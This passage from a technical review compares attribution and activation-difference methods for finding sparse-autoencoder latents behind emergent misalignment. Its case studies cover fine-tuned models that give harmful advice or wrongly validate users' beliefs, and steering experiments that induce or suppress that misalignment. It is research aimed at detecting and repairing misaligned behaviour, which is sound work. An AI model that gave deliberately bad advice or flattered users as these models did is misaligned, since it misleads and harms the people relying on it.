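Suppose a latent for medical topics is 3 above its average on a health question and raises the log-probability of both answers by 0.4 per unit. Its attribution is 1.2 for each answer, so its score is zero. A latent for contempt is only 1 above its average, but it raises the bad answer by 0.5 per unit and lowers the acceptable one by 0.3. Its score is 0.8, so it ranks first.

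Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the approximation is poor when the gradient varies between p_t and p̄, for example when the answer's probability has already levelled off. Integrated gradients would reduce this error.

Their formula also ignores the part of the sparse autoencoder that determines whether a latent is active. With two million directions in a space of far fewer dimensions, many directions must overlap. If one latent has an activation of 10 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with a second latent's direction, the first latent alone contributes a component of 4 along the second direction, even when the second latent is inactive. Attribution may then credit the second latent with an effect that the first produced. The score can also miss a latent that becomes active only after the model starts answering, because the average covers only the prompt.

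### Health advice and misplaced agreement

In the first of two case studies, the model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and selected the 100 latents with the highest scores. Many had directions close to those of words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". For comparison, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between this model and a separate aligned model.

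The researchers then steered with every latent on both lists, either suppressing it in the misaligned model or adding it to an aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. In both directions, the attribution list had more latents that changed the behaviour than the activation-difference list, and the average change was larger.

The second case study repeated the procedure with a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. With 148 pairs of answers and 100 latents per method, attribution did better again. For both cases, Dupre la Tour and Mossing show the number of effective latents and the average changes only in graphs. In the text, they state which method did better but not by how much.

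The same latent had the highest attribution score in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than steering with any other latent on either list. The 53% must be in percentage points, since the aligned model showed no misalignment without steering. The latent is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it makes answers aggressive and extreme, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

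Attribution therefore found a latent with a strong effect, but probably not a specific one. A latent that makes all answers more extreme could make bad advice more malicious and agreement more enthusiastic without representing either behaviour.

### Two changes at once

The two methods differed in more than the score. Activation difference compared two models, while attribution compared two answers from one model.

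| | Misaligned model against aligned model | Bad answer against acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | tested | not tested |
| Attribution | not tested | tested |

Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from a better control. Two answers by one model to the same prompt share most of the traits, such as tone and length, that fine-tuning can change between two models.

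Either of the missing tests would help separate the explanations. To test attribution on two models, a researcher could multiply each latent's activation difference between the models by its gradient. To test activation difference on two answers, a researcher would have to measure activations at the answer tokens, since the prompt activations are identical. This second test would be activation-difference analysis in the strict sense, with misaligned answers as targets and acceptable answers as controls. Neither of the scores that Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared quite fits that description. The test would also bring back the risk of mismatch, because the answers may differ in length and vocabulary.

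The final test, at least, was not biased towards attribution the way zeroing neurons in BERT was biased towards integrated gradients. Steering pushes on a latent at every token, whether or not the latent was active, while attribution estimates what would happen if an active latent returned to its average. But a ranking by gradient alone, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report, suits steering and might have done even better.

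### The activation ranking in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the earlier procedure to four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They improved the control by comparing each model fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. Changes caused by any training on medical questions, for example, should then cancel out.

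Vetter and colleagues ranked the latents by activation difference and looked at the 200 largest increases in each field. Most of these latents had nothing to do with alignment and responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation. So they read the latents' descriptions and picked 126 candidates by hand, favouring themes such as manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass safety rules. Steering with 25 of these (20%) produced coherent misaligned answers. The strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

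The size of the activation difference did not correlate with the effect of steering. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents from the same top 200. For each latent, they took the highest misalignment rate it reached while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The table shows the average of these rates.

| Model | Picked by description | Random from the top 200 |
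|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Activation difference alone would have given a researcher a list of latents, almost none of which worked. People did most of the useful selection by reading the descriptions. However, the missing correlation applies only to latents already on the shortlist, whose activation differences may be too similar to be informative. The random latents also came from the shortlist, so the experiment did not test whether the shortlist was better than a random sample of all latents.

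### Latents that became less active

The most favourable evidence for activation difference comes from latents that Wang and colleagues at first set aside because their activity fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) took the 1,000 GPT-4o latents whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and steered the misaligned models with each one to restore the lost activity.

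The latent whose activation decreased most also repaired the models best, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. The other effective latents increased incoherence. OpenAI calls this latent the "assistant persona" feature. It is most active at the marker that opens each assistant message and on documents that explain or instruct. In this case, ranking by activation difference alone would have found the best latent.

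The other nine of the ten most effective latents ranked between 66th and 950th. Two were below 850th, so more effective latents probably lie beyond the cut-off of 1,000. The procedure worked because the researchers steered with a thousand latents, which made up for the imprecise ranking.

Many of these latents made misaligned models behave well when restored, but seldom made the original model misaligned when suppressed. OpenAI interprets them as protective features, unlike the toxic-persona latent, which can steer a model towards or away from misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found similar protective effects in open models. In Llama, reactivating a latent for claims about the assistant's role lowered the misalignment rate after bad medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

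### Multiplying the difference by the gradient

A researcher can use activation difference and gradient together by multiplying them. The product is the attribution score from the first section, with the control's activation as the baseline.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested such products on feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which the model should continue with "are" and "is". They ranked the neurons, then set all except the top k to their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also set only the top k to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

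They compared integrated gradients with a method called RelP. Both multiply a neuron's activation difference within a pair by a gradient, but RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified version of the network that treats the attention weights, the normalisation factor and the gate inside the activation function as constants for the given input. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment.

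With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions as two) were enough for nearly perfect results on both checks, while integrated gradients needed more. Both methods used the same activation differences, so the improvement came from the gradient, which measures each neuron's influence. The experiment does not show how well activation difference would have worked without a gradient.

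Arora and colleagues got similar results when they removed the control sentences and multiplied the gradient by the raw activation. Raw activation alone had done badly in BERT and Llama-7B.

### How accurate is attribution?

Attribution estimates can also be wrong. Zhang and Wang measured the errors by comparing the estimates with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects, mainly attention heads, and divided the average error by the range of true effects. The errors were between 42% and 69% for facts, the subject for which knowledge neurons were invented, and between 7% and 44% for the other tasks.

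Errors of this size can change a ranking. Attribution underestimated by a factor of 4.4 the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names. The head ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 heads by attribution would have missed it. A shortlist based on activation difference can miss an important latent in the same way.

Zhang and Wang propose detecting such errors by calculating the next term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the gradient changes. Suppose that changing an activation by δ changes the output measure by 2δ − 0.5δ². Attribution keeps only the first term, 2δ. At δ = 1, it predicts 2 when the true effect is 1.5. At δ = 3, it predicts 6, but the true effect is still 1.5. The second term is 0.25 times the size of the first at δ = 1 and 0.75 times at δ = 3. A large ratio suggests that attribution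 may be inaccurate.

In Pythia-410M, a warning threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. Adding the second term to the estimate takes one more backward pass and usually reduces the error. In GPT-2, it cut the error on sentences like the one about John and Mary from 18% to 12%, and calculating the correction in five smaller steps cut it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error on the same task, while five steps brought it slightly below the uncorrected error. For facts, the error stayed above 30% in every model, even with five steps. Integrated gradients did no better in the three models where it was practical for Zhang and Wang to run it.

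How much the correction helps also depends on the type of component. It made little difference for feed-forward neurons measured after their activation function, because their effects were already nearly linear. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead using exact measurements from a few prompts to learn each component's recurring error, then correcting the average estimates. They have not yet tested this method on sparse features such as SAE latents.

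Other comparisons give mixed results. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between attribution and exact patching overall, and above 0.95 in the top 5%. The higher correlation at the top is encouraging for shortlists, which depend mostly on that part of the ranking. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, attribution's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the exact effects. In π0.5, directional changes to the input had the largest positive effect by attribution's estimate, but patching showed a negative effect.

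*MIB* evaluates methods by the circuits they find rather than by the accuracy of their individual estimates. It includes a model that its creators trained to contain a known circuit, so they could compare that circuit with the connections each method ranked highly.

| Method | AUC for the known circuit |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 0.28 |
| Gradient attribution | 0.73 |
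| Integrated gradients, moving the inputs | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the activations | 0.81 |

Exact patching did worse than a random ranking, even though attribution only approximates it. *MIB* suggests two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that the researchers used fewer examples, and the effect of changing one connection may not predict the effect of changing many together. More accurate estimates of individual effects therefore do not guarantee a better circuit.

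In models that learned their circuits in ordinary training, integrated gradients did best on average, but not in every case. For the John-and-Mary task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's was 0.02 with the version of integrated gradients that varies the inputs, and 0.15 with gradient attribution. For difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the gap was 0.22 with integrated gradients and 0.18 with gradient attribution.

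These measurements don't give the error of the attribution scores in the OpenAI case studies, which used latents from a much larger sparse autoencoder and averaged over whole prompts. Checking those scores directly would be feasible, because setting each of the 100 selected latents to its average, one at a time, on all 70 answers in the health case would take 7,000 forward passes.
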